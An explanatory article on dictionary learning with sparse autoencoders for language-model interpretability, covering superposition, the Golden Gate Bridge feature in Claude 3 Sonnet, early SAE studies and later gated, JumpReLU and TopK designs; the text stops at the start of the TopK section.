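# Dictionary learning on language model activations and the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

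## Activations, neurons and superposition

Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in March 2024, has a pattern of internal activity that becomes strong almost only where a text refers to the Golden Gate Bridge. When Templeton, Conerly and colleagues held that pattern at ten times its maximum strength (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024), the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

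Such a pattern is called a *feature*, and researchers find features by *dictionary learning*. They record a model's internal numbers on a large body of text, then compute a set of directions, the *dictionary*, so that each recording is approximately the sum of just a few of them. They don't specify a bridge or any other concept beforehand, but work out afterwards what each feature responds to, mostly by looking at the text on which it is active. The method relies on two hypotheses about how language models store information.

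### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector for "Gate" can reflect the "Golden" before it. The MLP works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each number the nonlinear function produces is the output of one *neuron*.

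Neither part overwrites the token's vector. Each adds its output to it, so that after layer $\ell$ the vector is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

This running sum is the *residual stream*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as the shared channel through which all the components exchange information. An *activation* is the list of numbers at one place in the model for one token. The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from residual stream activations halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet.

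### Concepts as directions

An activation of $d$ numbers is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, and a direction in that space is a vector of length 1. Multiplying an activation and a direction entry by entry and adding up the products gives their dot product, which measures how far the activation points along the direction. Adding a multiple of the direction to the activation moves the activation along that direction.

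According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, models represent concepts in just this way. An activation $h$ would then be roughly a weighted sum,

$$h \approx \alpha_1\phi_1 + \alpha_2\phi_2 + \dots,$$

where each $\phi_i$ is the direction for one concept and $\alpha_i$ is its strength on the current token. The best-known early evidence came from word embeddings, which give every word one fixed vector. Mikolov and colleagues found that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" leads approximately to "queen", as if a single direction carried gender.

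*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect networks to represent concepts as directions. Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step, while a concept stored in a more complicated form would take several. The paper also separates two claims that the hypothesis combines. The first is that an activation breaks down into parts that a person can understand independently, and the second is that each part is a direction. The first could be true even if the second is false.

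The evidence favours a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis. Simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in activations, and adding a direction often changes a model's output as expected. But Barez and colleagues list many counterexamples, including concepts that occupy curved or multidimensional shapes. They treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

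The literature uses "feature" both for a direction in a dictionary that somebody has computed and for a direction that the model itself uses. Strictly, only the first is a feature, and the second is an *underlying factor*. Researchers hope that features match underlying factors, and much of the later argument about dictionary learning is over how often they do.

### Neurons that respond to several things

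The simplest way for a model to represent concepts would be to use one neuron for each. We have some reason to expect this in an MLP, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which sets the neuron axes apart from other directions. The residual stream has no such special axes, at least to a first approximation. An engineer could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and the model would compute exactly the same thing.

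Some neurons correspond to a single concept, such as the neurons that detect curves in the vision model Inception v1. But another neuron in the same model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and in language models, neurons that match one concept seem to be rare. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One of those neurons was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text.

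A neuron of this kind is called *polysemantic*, while one that responds to a single concept is called *monosemantic*. Polysemantic neurons are hard to work with. A researcher who sees that this one is active cannot tell whether the model is processing a citation or a sentence of Korean, and switching it off might disturb how the model handles all four.

### The superposition hypothesis

Training may produce such neurons because a model has more factors to represent than it has neurons. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, a model stores more underlying factors than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. High-dimensional geometry makes this plausible. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$.

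Superposition causes interference, which means that when one factor is active, the readings for the others change a little too. For example, three factors, A, B and C, can be represented in a plane by vectors of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two. The dot product of each vector with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. We can read off all three factors and then apply a ReLU, a common nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

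| Factors active at strength 1 | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is active, the interference is all negative and the ReLU removes it, so the readings are exactly right. Two dimensions can therefore represent three factors without error when only one is active. When A and B are both active, each reads at half its true strength. When all three are active, their vectors cancel and every reading is zero.

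So the scheme works only if factors are *sparse*, meaning that each is inactive most of the time. If each of the three is active on half of all tokens, independently of the others, then two or more are active together on 57% of the tokens where any is active. If each is active on one token in ten, the share drops to about 10%, and at one in a hundred it is about 1%. Many concepts in language are far rarer than that. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models know about people, including the paper's own authors, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens.

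Sparsity also helps an outside observer work backwards from the activation to the strengths of the factors. Strengths of 1, 1 and 0 for A, B and C give the same point in the plane as strengths of 2, 2 and 1, because adding equal amounts of all three doesn't move the point. The observer therefore can't tell from the activation alone which strengths are correct. Preferring the explanation with the fewest active factors selects 1, 1 and 0, which restores the full strengths of A and B that the simple reading had halved. Dictionary learning relies on the same preference, but it must also find the directions.

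### What the toy models showed

The triangle shows that superposition can work, but not that training would ever find it. Elhage and colleagues tested this on networks so small that they knew the right answer. They generated lists $x$ of artificial factors, each zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list into fewer numbers, $h = Wx$, and then recover it as

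$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b),$$

where training sets the matrix $W$ and the offsets $b$. Each column of $W$ is the direction that the network has given to one factor. The training penalty was the squared error, with a higher weight on some factors than on others.

With five factors and two dimensions, the outcome depended on sparsity. When all the factors were always active, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two pairs, with the factors in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so an active factor gives its neighbours a false positive reading of about 0.3, which a ReLU alone would let through. The trained networks learned slightly negative offsets, which cut off these small readings.

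Without the ReLU, superposition never appeared, however sparse the data, because in a linear network the harm from interference always outweighs the benefit of storing an extra factor. The change from one arrangement to another was abrupt. In the smallest case, with two factors and one dimension, the best solution jumped from ignoring one factor to storing both in opposite directions as sparsity and relative importance crossed a boundary.

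These experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition. They provide much weaker evidence about Claude 3 Sonnet. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear which results carry over to real networks. They expected superposition itself to generalise but were much less sure that the regular geometric arrangement of features would.

Polysemantic neurons in real models are weaker evidence of superposition than they seem, because they can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example in which a model has one on-off neuron and must predict the next token in four equally common situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in just one situation, the model predicts perfectly there and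 has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires in two of the four, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

Neurons can also respond to several unrelated features without superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) mentions the simplest case, in which the space has more than enough dimensions for all the features, but their directions don't line up with individual neurons. Barez and colleagues add that dictionary learning can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so its success doesn't prove that superposition is present. As of late 2026, superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and some researchers have begun to argue that individual neurons are interpretable after all.

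### Disentanglement and dictionary learning

People often say that dictionary learning "disentangles" a model's activations. The word comes from an older line of research that, unlike dictionary learning, assumed there were no more factors to represent than dimensions to represent them in. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) describes the idea that a few factors, such as the content of an image and the positions of the objects in it, generate complicated data. A disentangled representation gives each factor its own coordinate, so that changing one factor changes one coordinate. To find such representations, researchers usually trained a network that compressed the data into a small set of numbers. Locatello and colleagues used ten, a standard choice.

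Dictionary learning assumes that there are more features than neurons. Bricken and colleagues extracted 4,096 features from the 512 neurons of their small transformer in the dictionary they studied most closely. Having more features than neurons makes this a different kind of problem, because even if the 4,096 directions were known, finding their strengths on a given token would mean solving 512 equations for 4,096 unknowns. Infinitely many solutions exist, and only the requirement that nearly all the strengths be zero narrows them down. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the older research may have struggled partly because its networks were using superposition to hold many rare factors that the research did not allow for.

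In that research, Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can recover the true factors from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data. For any set of independent factors, another set that thoroughly mixes them would produce exactly the same observations. The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models and found that random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Dictionary learning needs assumptions too. It assumes that factors combine by addition and that few are active at once. If a model stores a concept differently, the procedure will still return a list of features.

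### From images to language models

The assumption of sparsity comes from neuroscience, where dictionary learning is called *sparse coding*. Bruno Olshausen and David Field had shown that a search for sparse descriptions of natural images could explain why certain cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to small patches of an image with a particular orientation. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), they examined codes with more elements than the input has dimensions. The elements of such a code overlap, and sparsity selects only those needed to describe a given image. Olshausen and Field studied how neurons encode the outside world, whereas interpretability researchers look for a sparse code that describes the activations of a model's neurons.

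*Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to language. A word such as "tie" has one embedding but several senses, including a garment, a drawn match and a physical act. Arora and colleagues argued that the word's vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had, with more weight on the more common senses. A single vector can be split into a sum in endless ways, so the vector for "tie" is not enough to identify the senses. Arora and colleagues therefore fitted all words at once, describing each as a combination of a few directions from a shared set of about 2,000. If a direction used for "tie" also helps to describe "shoe" and "jacket", it is a good candidate for the clothing sense. Elhage and colleagues know of no mention of superposition in artificial neural networks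 earlier than this paper.

Embeddings of that kind are the same in every sentence. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen, Olshausen and colleagues, 2021) applied dictionary learning to activations, which change with the context. The researchers learned one dictionary for all the layers of a 12-layer version of BERT, an early transformer, with more directions than dimensions and no negative strengths. One feature responded to the word "left". At the input it was active on every sense of the word, including the left hand, the left wing of a party and money left over. By the fourth layer its strongest activations were all on "left" in the sense of departing. A classifier using only this feature's strength could tell the verb from the other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, against 96.3% for a BERT model given extra training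 to label parts of speech. The dictionary had separated the two meanings without anyone labelling them, but this was a test on one word, which the researchers picked after seeing the feature.

Yun and colleagues found the strengths by fitting each activation to the dictionary through repeated small corrections. The sparse autoencoder, which Anthropic used on Claude 3 Sonnet, computes them in a single pass through a small neural network.

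## How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network, separate from the language model, that learns to output the same activation it receives. It must first express the activation as a list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the activation by multiplying each feature's direction in its dictionary by that feature's strength and adding up the results.

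Lee Sharkey and colleagues had already tried sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer. Two studies published a few weeks apart in the autumn of 2023 then made sparse autoencoders the usual way to do dictionary learning on language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used open models of up to 410 million parameters in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, used a much smaller one-layer transformer.

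### Collecting activations

The language model's weights stay fixed while the autoencoder trains. Researchers choose one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a particular layer, run the model on a large body of text and save the activations from that place. Bricken and colleagues used 40 million passages from the Pile, a public text collection, and kept the activations for 250 tokens from each. They trained on just over 8 billion of the resulting 10 billion activations, using each one once. They shuffled the activations so that every training batch mixed many passages.

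The activations also need a common scale so that settings chosen for one language model can carry over to another. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes multiplying all of them by a single constant that makes their average length $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of entries in an activation. Without this step, the same penalty on strengths would have less effect in a model with larger activations, because doubling every activation quadruples the squared error but only doubles the penalty.

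### Encoder, decoder and penalty

The SAE has $m$ features, a number that the researchers fix in advance and that is usually several times $n$ or more. Its first half, the encoder, computes the strength of each feature on an activation $x$:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

The vector $w_i$ is what the feature looks for, and the offset $b_i$ acts as a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues found that these offsets were always negative in practice, so a feature stays at zero unless the activation points far enough along $w_i$. The second half, the decoder, adds up the feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector $c$:

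$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Training adjusts all the $w_i$, $b_i$, $d_i$ and $c$ to make the following loss small on average:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

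Every small reduction in a feature's strength reduces the L1 penalty, until the strength reaches zero. Penalising L0, the number of active features, would be more direct, but Barez and colleagues explain that it would give gradient descent no gradient to use, since lowering a strength from 0.50 to 0.49 leaves that number unchanged. But the L1 penalty also lowers the strengths of features that should be active, an effect known as shrinkage, which later designs try to remove.

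The penalty includes the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, the length of the feature's direction, so that training can't lower the penalty just by rescaling. If the penalty were only the sum of the strengths, training could halve every strength and double the length of every direction. This would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, and repeating it would bring the penalty close to zero with as many features active as before. Penalising the product of strength and length prevents this because the rescaling leaves the product unchanged.

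Bricken and colleagues had closed the same loophole by forcing every direction to have length 1. Anthropic later let the lengths vary and included them in the penalty. Its researchers believed this was the most important change to their training method since the 2023 study. After training, they rescaled each direction to length 1 and multiplied the feature's strength to compensate.

### Choosing among codes that fit

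Suppose the dictionary consists of the same three vectors in a plane, with 120 degrees between any two: A = (1, 0), B = (−½, √3/2) and C = (−½, −√3/2). If the activation is $x = (2, 0)$, the code (2, 0, 0), or strength 2 on A and 0 on B and C, reproduces $x$ exactly. So does (2 + t, t, t) for every t above zero, because equal amounts of A, B and C sum to zero.

The reconstruction error is the same for all these codes, but the L1 norm is 2 for the sparse code and 2 + 3t for the others. Adding an L1 penalty to the loss therefore makes (2, 0, 0) the best of the exact codes.

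The ReLU also matters because it rules out negative strengths. A and B together, each at strength 1, give the same point as C at strength −1. If negative strengths were possible, using C alone would have a lower penalty, 1 instead of 2.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard argument for when sparsity singles out one code. Two different codes with at most $k$ active features each can give the same activation only if some combination of $2k$ or fewer directions cancels out. For random directions, this almost never happens once the number of dimensions is around $k \log(m/k)$, where $m$ is the total number of features. With a million features, 100 of them active at once, about 920 dimensions are enough, and a typical transformer has 4,096. Reading the feature strengths off with a purely linear map would take about 20,000 dimensions.

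These figures are encouraging, but they apply to a dictionary that is already known and whose directions are roughly random. Barez and colleagues think substantial overlap between directions is probably unavoidable in language models. With that much overlap, several sparse codes may fit the same activation.

Training also adjusts the directions, and the penalty helps determine where they end up. Suppose that many activations lie near (1, 1) and the dictionary has only a horizontal and a vertical direction, each of length 1. Reproducing (1, 1) takes both features at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single diagonal feature of length 1 could reproduce it with a strength of √2, reducing the penalty to about 1.41. So the loss falls when directions line up with combinations that recur often. This is the basic reason to expect a feature for a landmark that shifts activations the same way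 whenever it comes up. It is also a reason to expect a large dictionary to contain many narrow features where a person would have expected a single broad one.

### The training loop

Training starts from random directions. At each step, the SAE encodes and decodes a batch of activations, and an optimiser adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss. Anthropic's 2024 recipe uses batches of 2,048 or 4,096 activations and runs for about 200,000 steps. The penalty weight $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises to its final value, typically 5, over the first 5% of the run. A penalty that is too strong early on can push features to zero before they have become useful.

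If the ReLU outputs zero for a feature on every token, small changes to the feature's weights don't affect the loss, so training leaves them unchanged. Bricken and colleagues dealt with these dead features by *resampling*. Four times during training, they took each feature that had been inactive for the last 12,500 steps and reset it to point towards an activation that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Even so, 168 of the 4,096 features in their main dictionary were dead at the end. Anthropic's later setup left under 1% dead without resampling.

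The SAE's encoder and decoder can share weights, with $w_i$ equal to $d_i$. Cunningham and colleagues did this, partly to save memory and partly because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be nearly the same as the one that represents it. Bricken and colleagues kept the weights separate and found that they differed. Their dictionary had three features for different kinds of base64 text (a way of writing arbitrary data in letters and digits). The three decoder directions were similar, but the encoder vectors pointed further apart, which helps distinguish the three kinds. Neel Nanda, who replicated the study on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors, where 1 means they point the same way.

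No known rule gives the right value of $\lambda$. Anthropic tested three values on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer, with 131,072 features each time:

| $\lambda$ | Average number of active features (L0) | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| 5 | 33 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

"Loss recovered" measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. At 100%, the model predicts as well as it does with the real activation, and at 0%, it does as badly as when the activation is replaced with zeros. A higher sparsity penalty leaves fewer features active on each token but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

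Cunningham and colleagues saw the same smooth trade-off, with no bend in the curve to suggest a natural stopping point. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts. A low loss isn't the real goal, so Bricken and colleagues looked for another single measure of whether an SAE was working. They found none satisfactory and relied partly on reading through the features.

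### One pass or many

Classical sparse coding has a decoder but no encoder. For each activation, it holds the dictionary fixed and searches for the strengths that minimise the reconstruction error plus the penalty. One standard algorithm, ISTA, starts with every strength at zero. It measures how far the unexplained part of the activation points along each direction, adjusts the strengths accordingly, lowers them slightly to account for the penalty, and repeats.

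In the triangle example, if A and B are both active at strength 1 and the penalty is small enough to ignore, the first round gives strengths of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Half of the activation is still unexplained, so the second round raises the strengths to 0.75, 0.75 and 0. The third round gives 0.875, 0.875 and 0, and further rounds bring the strengths closer to the correct values of 1, 1 and 0.

An encoder that makes one pass, with the three directions as its weights, stops at 0.5. Other weights don't solve the problem. The reading for A should be 1 when A is active alone, with B, or with C. These three activations are points in the plane that don't lie on one line. A linear reading, even with an offset, that equals 1 at three such points equals 1 everywhere, so it would also be 1 when only B is active.

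O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved more generally that when two or more factors can be active at once, one linear map followed by a simple nonlinear function cannot recover every sparse code, even where an ideal method could. This shortfall is called the *amortisation gap*. The name borrows the financial term for spreading a cost over time, because an SAE optimises once, during training, while sparse coding optimises again for every activation.

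An SAE is faster than the classical methods, both in training and in computing feature strengths for new text. Bricken and colleagues tried several of those methods and gave them up, partly because they wanted to train on billions of activations. They also worried that iterative methods might be too strong. Such a method could recover factors that are present in an activation but that the language model cannot read, whereas an SAE's encoder resembles an MLP layer and should have similar powers. O'Neill and colleagues find this too restrictive, since an activation is itself the product of many rounds of attention and MLP computation.

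The loss in accuracy is measurable. *Matching pursuit* is an iterative method that picks the direction closest to what is still unexplained, subtracts its contribution and repeats. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a refined version of this method with trained encoders on the same fixed dictionaries, and the refined version's reconstruction error was 15 to 25% lower. On artificial data with 16 factors in 8 dimensions, O'Neill and colleagues found that full sparse coding matched the factors' true strengths over 10% better than an SAE did.

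But better codes have not reliably come with more understandable features. O'Neill and colleagues also trained dictionaries of 16,896 features on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and had GPT-4o describe 500 features from each and test the descriptions on new text. Features from an SAE and from an iterative method both had a median score of about 0.6 out of 1. The best score, 0.83, went to a third design, which encoded in a single pass like the SAE but had an extra layer in its encoder. This comparison is weak evidence because the researchers had not tuned the iterative method well and could not explain why the third design did so much better. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) similarly reports that on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, SAEs built on matching pursuit reconstructed activations better than ordinary ones but were worse for detecting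 known concepts from a few features and took much longer to train.

The encoder may not be the main weakness. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data and found that they did badly on combinations of factors that had never occurred together in training. Replacing the encoder with an iterative method while keeping the learned dictionary did not solve the problem, but the same method with the true dictionary recovered the factors almost perfectly. The learned directions were wrong, often by a lot. Classical dictionary learning found better directions in small problems but also failed when there were many factors. If real activations behave like this, a slower, more careful encoder would help less than a better dictionary.

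### Cunningham and colleagues: is it better than the alternatives?

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. They used 5 to 50 million activations, far fewer than Anthropic used, and a run took less than an hour on a single GPU.

The researchers used an automated score to compare features with other kinds of direction. GPT-4 read passages on which a feature was strongly active and wrote a description of the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's strength on each token of other passages, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. They scored 150 features from the SAE and 150 from each of four alternatives. Two were simple baselines: the residual stream's own axes and random directions. The others were principal component analysis (PCA),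 which finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which their distribution is furthest from a bell curve.

SAE features scored far higher than all four in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 ICA scored about as well, and in the last layer the SAE was hardly better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the scoring method may be partly responsible, because late features are often easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not given.

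The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five features in the layer 1 dictionary, an arbitrary sample, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The description that scored 0.55 was about the letter W and words that begin with it. The one that scored −0.11, about actions performed by a subject or object, did not help predict where the feature was active.

One objection to the comparison is that a PCA direction is harder to describe because it counts as active on half of the space, while an SAE feature is active only beyond a threshold. The researchers therefore reran PCA and ICA with only the strongest few directions active on each token, the same number as in the SAE. This removed at most a small part of the difference.

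They also tested whether the features affect the model's output. In a sentence where Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to somebody, the model should continue with "Bob". The researchers replaced "Bob" with "Vanessa", ran the model on the new sentence, copied some of the feature strengths from that run into the original run, and measured how close the predictions came to those for the Vanessa sentence. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, they got equally close with fewer SAE features than PCA directions, and with smaller changes to the activations. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, which is good evidence that sparsity was responsible.

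The dictionaries missed a good deal of the information in the activations. Replacing the real activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so this is a large loss for a change in one layer. The method also worked less well on MLP activations, where so many features were dead that there were sometimes fewer live features than neurons.

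### Bricken and colleagues: 4,096 features from 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to the MLP activations of a transformer they had trained on 100 billion tokens. They gave the transformer only one layer so that a feature's effect on the output would be almost linear, which let them calculate which next tokens the feature makes more likely. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the examples below come from the one with 4,096.

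*Towards Monosemanticity* gives its most thorough analysis to a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. The feature is inactive on some Arabic text, including several instances of the prefix "al-", but another Arabic feature is active in exactly those places.

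The feature's activity on Arabic text does not establish that the model uses it. When the researchers set the feature's strength to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they held it at its maximum while the model continued a list of the numbers from 1 to 10, the output changed in line with their interpretation. These results are stronger evidence, because the SAE is trained without information about what the model does with its activations.

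The Arabic feature was practically invisible in individual neurons. A search of the 20 examples that most strongly activated each neuron found only one example containing Arabic script. The neuron whose activity was most similar to the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had an Arabic feature whose activity correlated at 0.91 with the first feature's.

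The DNA feature responds to long strings of the letters A, C, G and T. The researchers wrote a simple test for such strings, and its correlation with the feature was 0.8. In most of the disagreements they looked at, the feature had correctly responded to DNA that the test was too strict to detect, for example where a space interrupted the sequence. The tokens it makes more likely are also DNA fragments, such as AGT and GCC. Again, no neuron matched the feature.

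Bricken and colleagues picked these features because they were easy to check, so the other four thousand may not be similar. One of the researchers also scored a random set of 162 features and neurons on a scale up to 14, without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. One person's judgement is weak evidence, but the gap is very wide, and features also scored higher than neurons in automated scoring.

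The researchers also tested whether features reflect what the model has learned or only patterns in the text. They shuffled the weights of the trained transformer and ran dictionary learning on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. The trained model's activations therefore contain structure that does not come from the text alone.

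A dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79% of the loss, and one of 131,072 features, trained with the same penalty weight, recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warn against reading such figures as the share of the model they have explained. They expect a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point should take more features than the last.

Both studies used language models that were tiny by current standards. Eight months after the second, Templeton and colleagues had a dictionary of 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, and researchers have since trained SAEs on GPT-4 and on open models with more than ten billion parameters. Barez and colleagues report that the L1 design now serves mainly as a baseline for newer designs.

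## Later encoder and loss designs

Most of the newer designs set out to remove the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. Suppose an activation contains one feature at a true strength of 2, the feature's direction has length 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. If the SAE gives the feature a strength of $f$, the loss is

$$(2-f)^2 + 0.4f.$$

A strength of 2 reconstructs the activation perfectly, for a loss of 0.8. Lowering the strength to 1.8 reduces the penalty by 0.08 and adds only 0.04 of squared error, which gives the minimum loss of 0.76. The shortfall is $\lambda/2$, here 0.2, whatever the true strength, so it is proportionally largest for weak features. A feature with a true strength of 0.5 comes out at 0.3, and one below 0.2 is set to zero. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet have this fault too, since Templeton and colleagues trained them with a ReLU and an L1 penalty.

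One way to fix shrinkage is to train an ordinary SAE and correct the feature strengths afterwards. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) froze the directions of an L1-trained SAE and trained only a new scale and offset for each feature. This removed the shrinkage but improved the SAE much less than their proposed design did. The L1 penalty apparently also leads training to worse directions, which rescaling can't fix.

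### Separating detection from strength

The ReLU also contributes to the problem. Before applying any nonlinear function, the encoder computes a reading $z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$ for feature $i$. Suppose this reading is about 2 when the feature is present, but interference from other features can push it as high as 0.3 when the feature is absent. A ReLU lets these false readings through. Lowering the offset $b_i$ by 0.3 removes them, but it also reduces the correct reading from 2 to 1.7. A threshold at 0.3 would set the false readings to zero and leave the reading of 2 unchanged. Several of the later designs learn such a threshold in different ways.

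The *gated SAE* that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues proposed computes a second reading, $g_i$, which only decides whether the feature is active:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} \text{ReLU}(z_i) & \text{if } g_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The two readings use the same encoder direction with different scales and offsets, so the design adds just two numbers per feature. Because they share a direction, $g_i$ is positive exactly when $z_i$ is above some threshold.

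The sparsity penalty applies to the gate and not to the strength. An on-off switch gives gradient descent nothing to work with, so the loss uses the positive part of $g_i$ instead:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \text{ReLU}(g_i) + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{gate}} \rVert^2.$$

Here $\hat{x}_{\text{gate}}$ is a second reconstruction, made from the gate readings alone. It forces the gate to detect features useful for reconstruction. The gate readings shrink, so the second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder to keep the shrunken values from influencing the dictionary. Unfreezing the copy made results worse.

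The extra reconstruction makes each training step take 50% more compute, so the researchers gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more features to keep the comparison fair. Gated SAEs still reconstructed better at every L0 in a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Google's Gemma-7B. At many places in these models, they needed only half as many active features to recover the same loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that ordinary SAEs have many barely active features, which raise L0 without helping much, and that pruning these might close part of the gap. People who rated features without knowing which type of SAE they came from scored the gated ones slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance.

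Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, removed the gate and trained the threshold $\theta_i$ of each feature directly. Their *JumpReLU SAE* uses

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active features}).$$

A penalty on the number of active features is the same whether a feature has strength 2 or 1.8, so it doesn't push the strength down. But the count still has no useful gradient on any single token.

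The loss averaged over many tokens, however, changes smoothly. Raising $\theta_i$ slightly switches the feature off on the few tokens whose readings were just above it. Each of those tokens avoids a penalty of $\lambda$ but is reconstructed less accurately. Training estimates both effects from the tokens whose readings fall in a narrow window around the threshold, then raises the threshold if the avoided penalty is larger than the added reconstruction error and lowers it if the error is larger. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide. The rest of the SAE learns from the reconstruction error alone.

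The researchers compared designs on Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of about 131,000 features at three layers and training each on 8 billion tokens. At the same L0, JumpReLU SAEs disturbed the language model's predictions less than gated SAEs did, and no more than TopK SAEs, which fix the number of active features. Each JumpReLU training step took less compute than a step of either alternative. Five raters judged 405 features and found those from the three designs about equally interpretable.

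One drawback of JumpReLU SAEs is that they have more features active on over 10% of tokens, which tend to be harder to interpret. These features made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call JumpReLU a mild improvement over existing methods.

### Fixing the number of active features

The *TopK SAE* has no sparsity penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest readings on each token, sets all the others to zero, and trains on the squared reconstruction error:

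$$f = \text{TopK}(z), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2.$$

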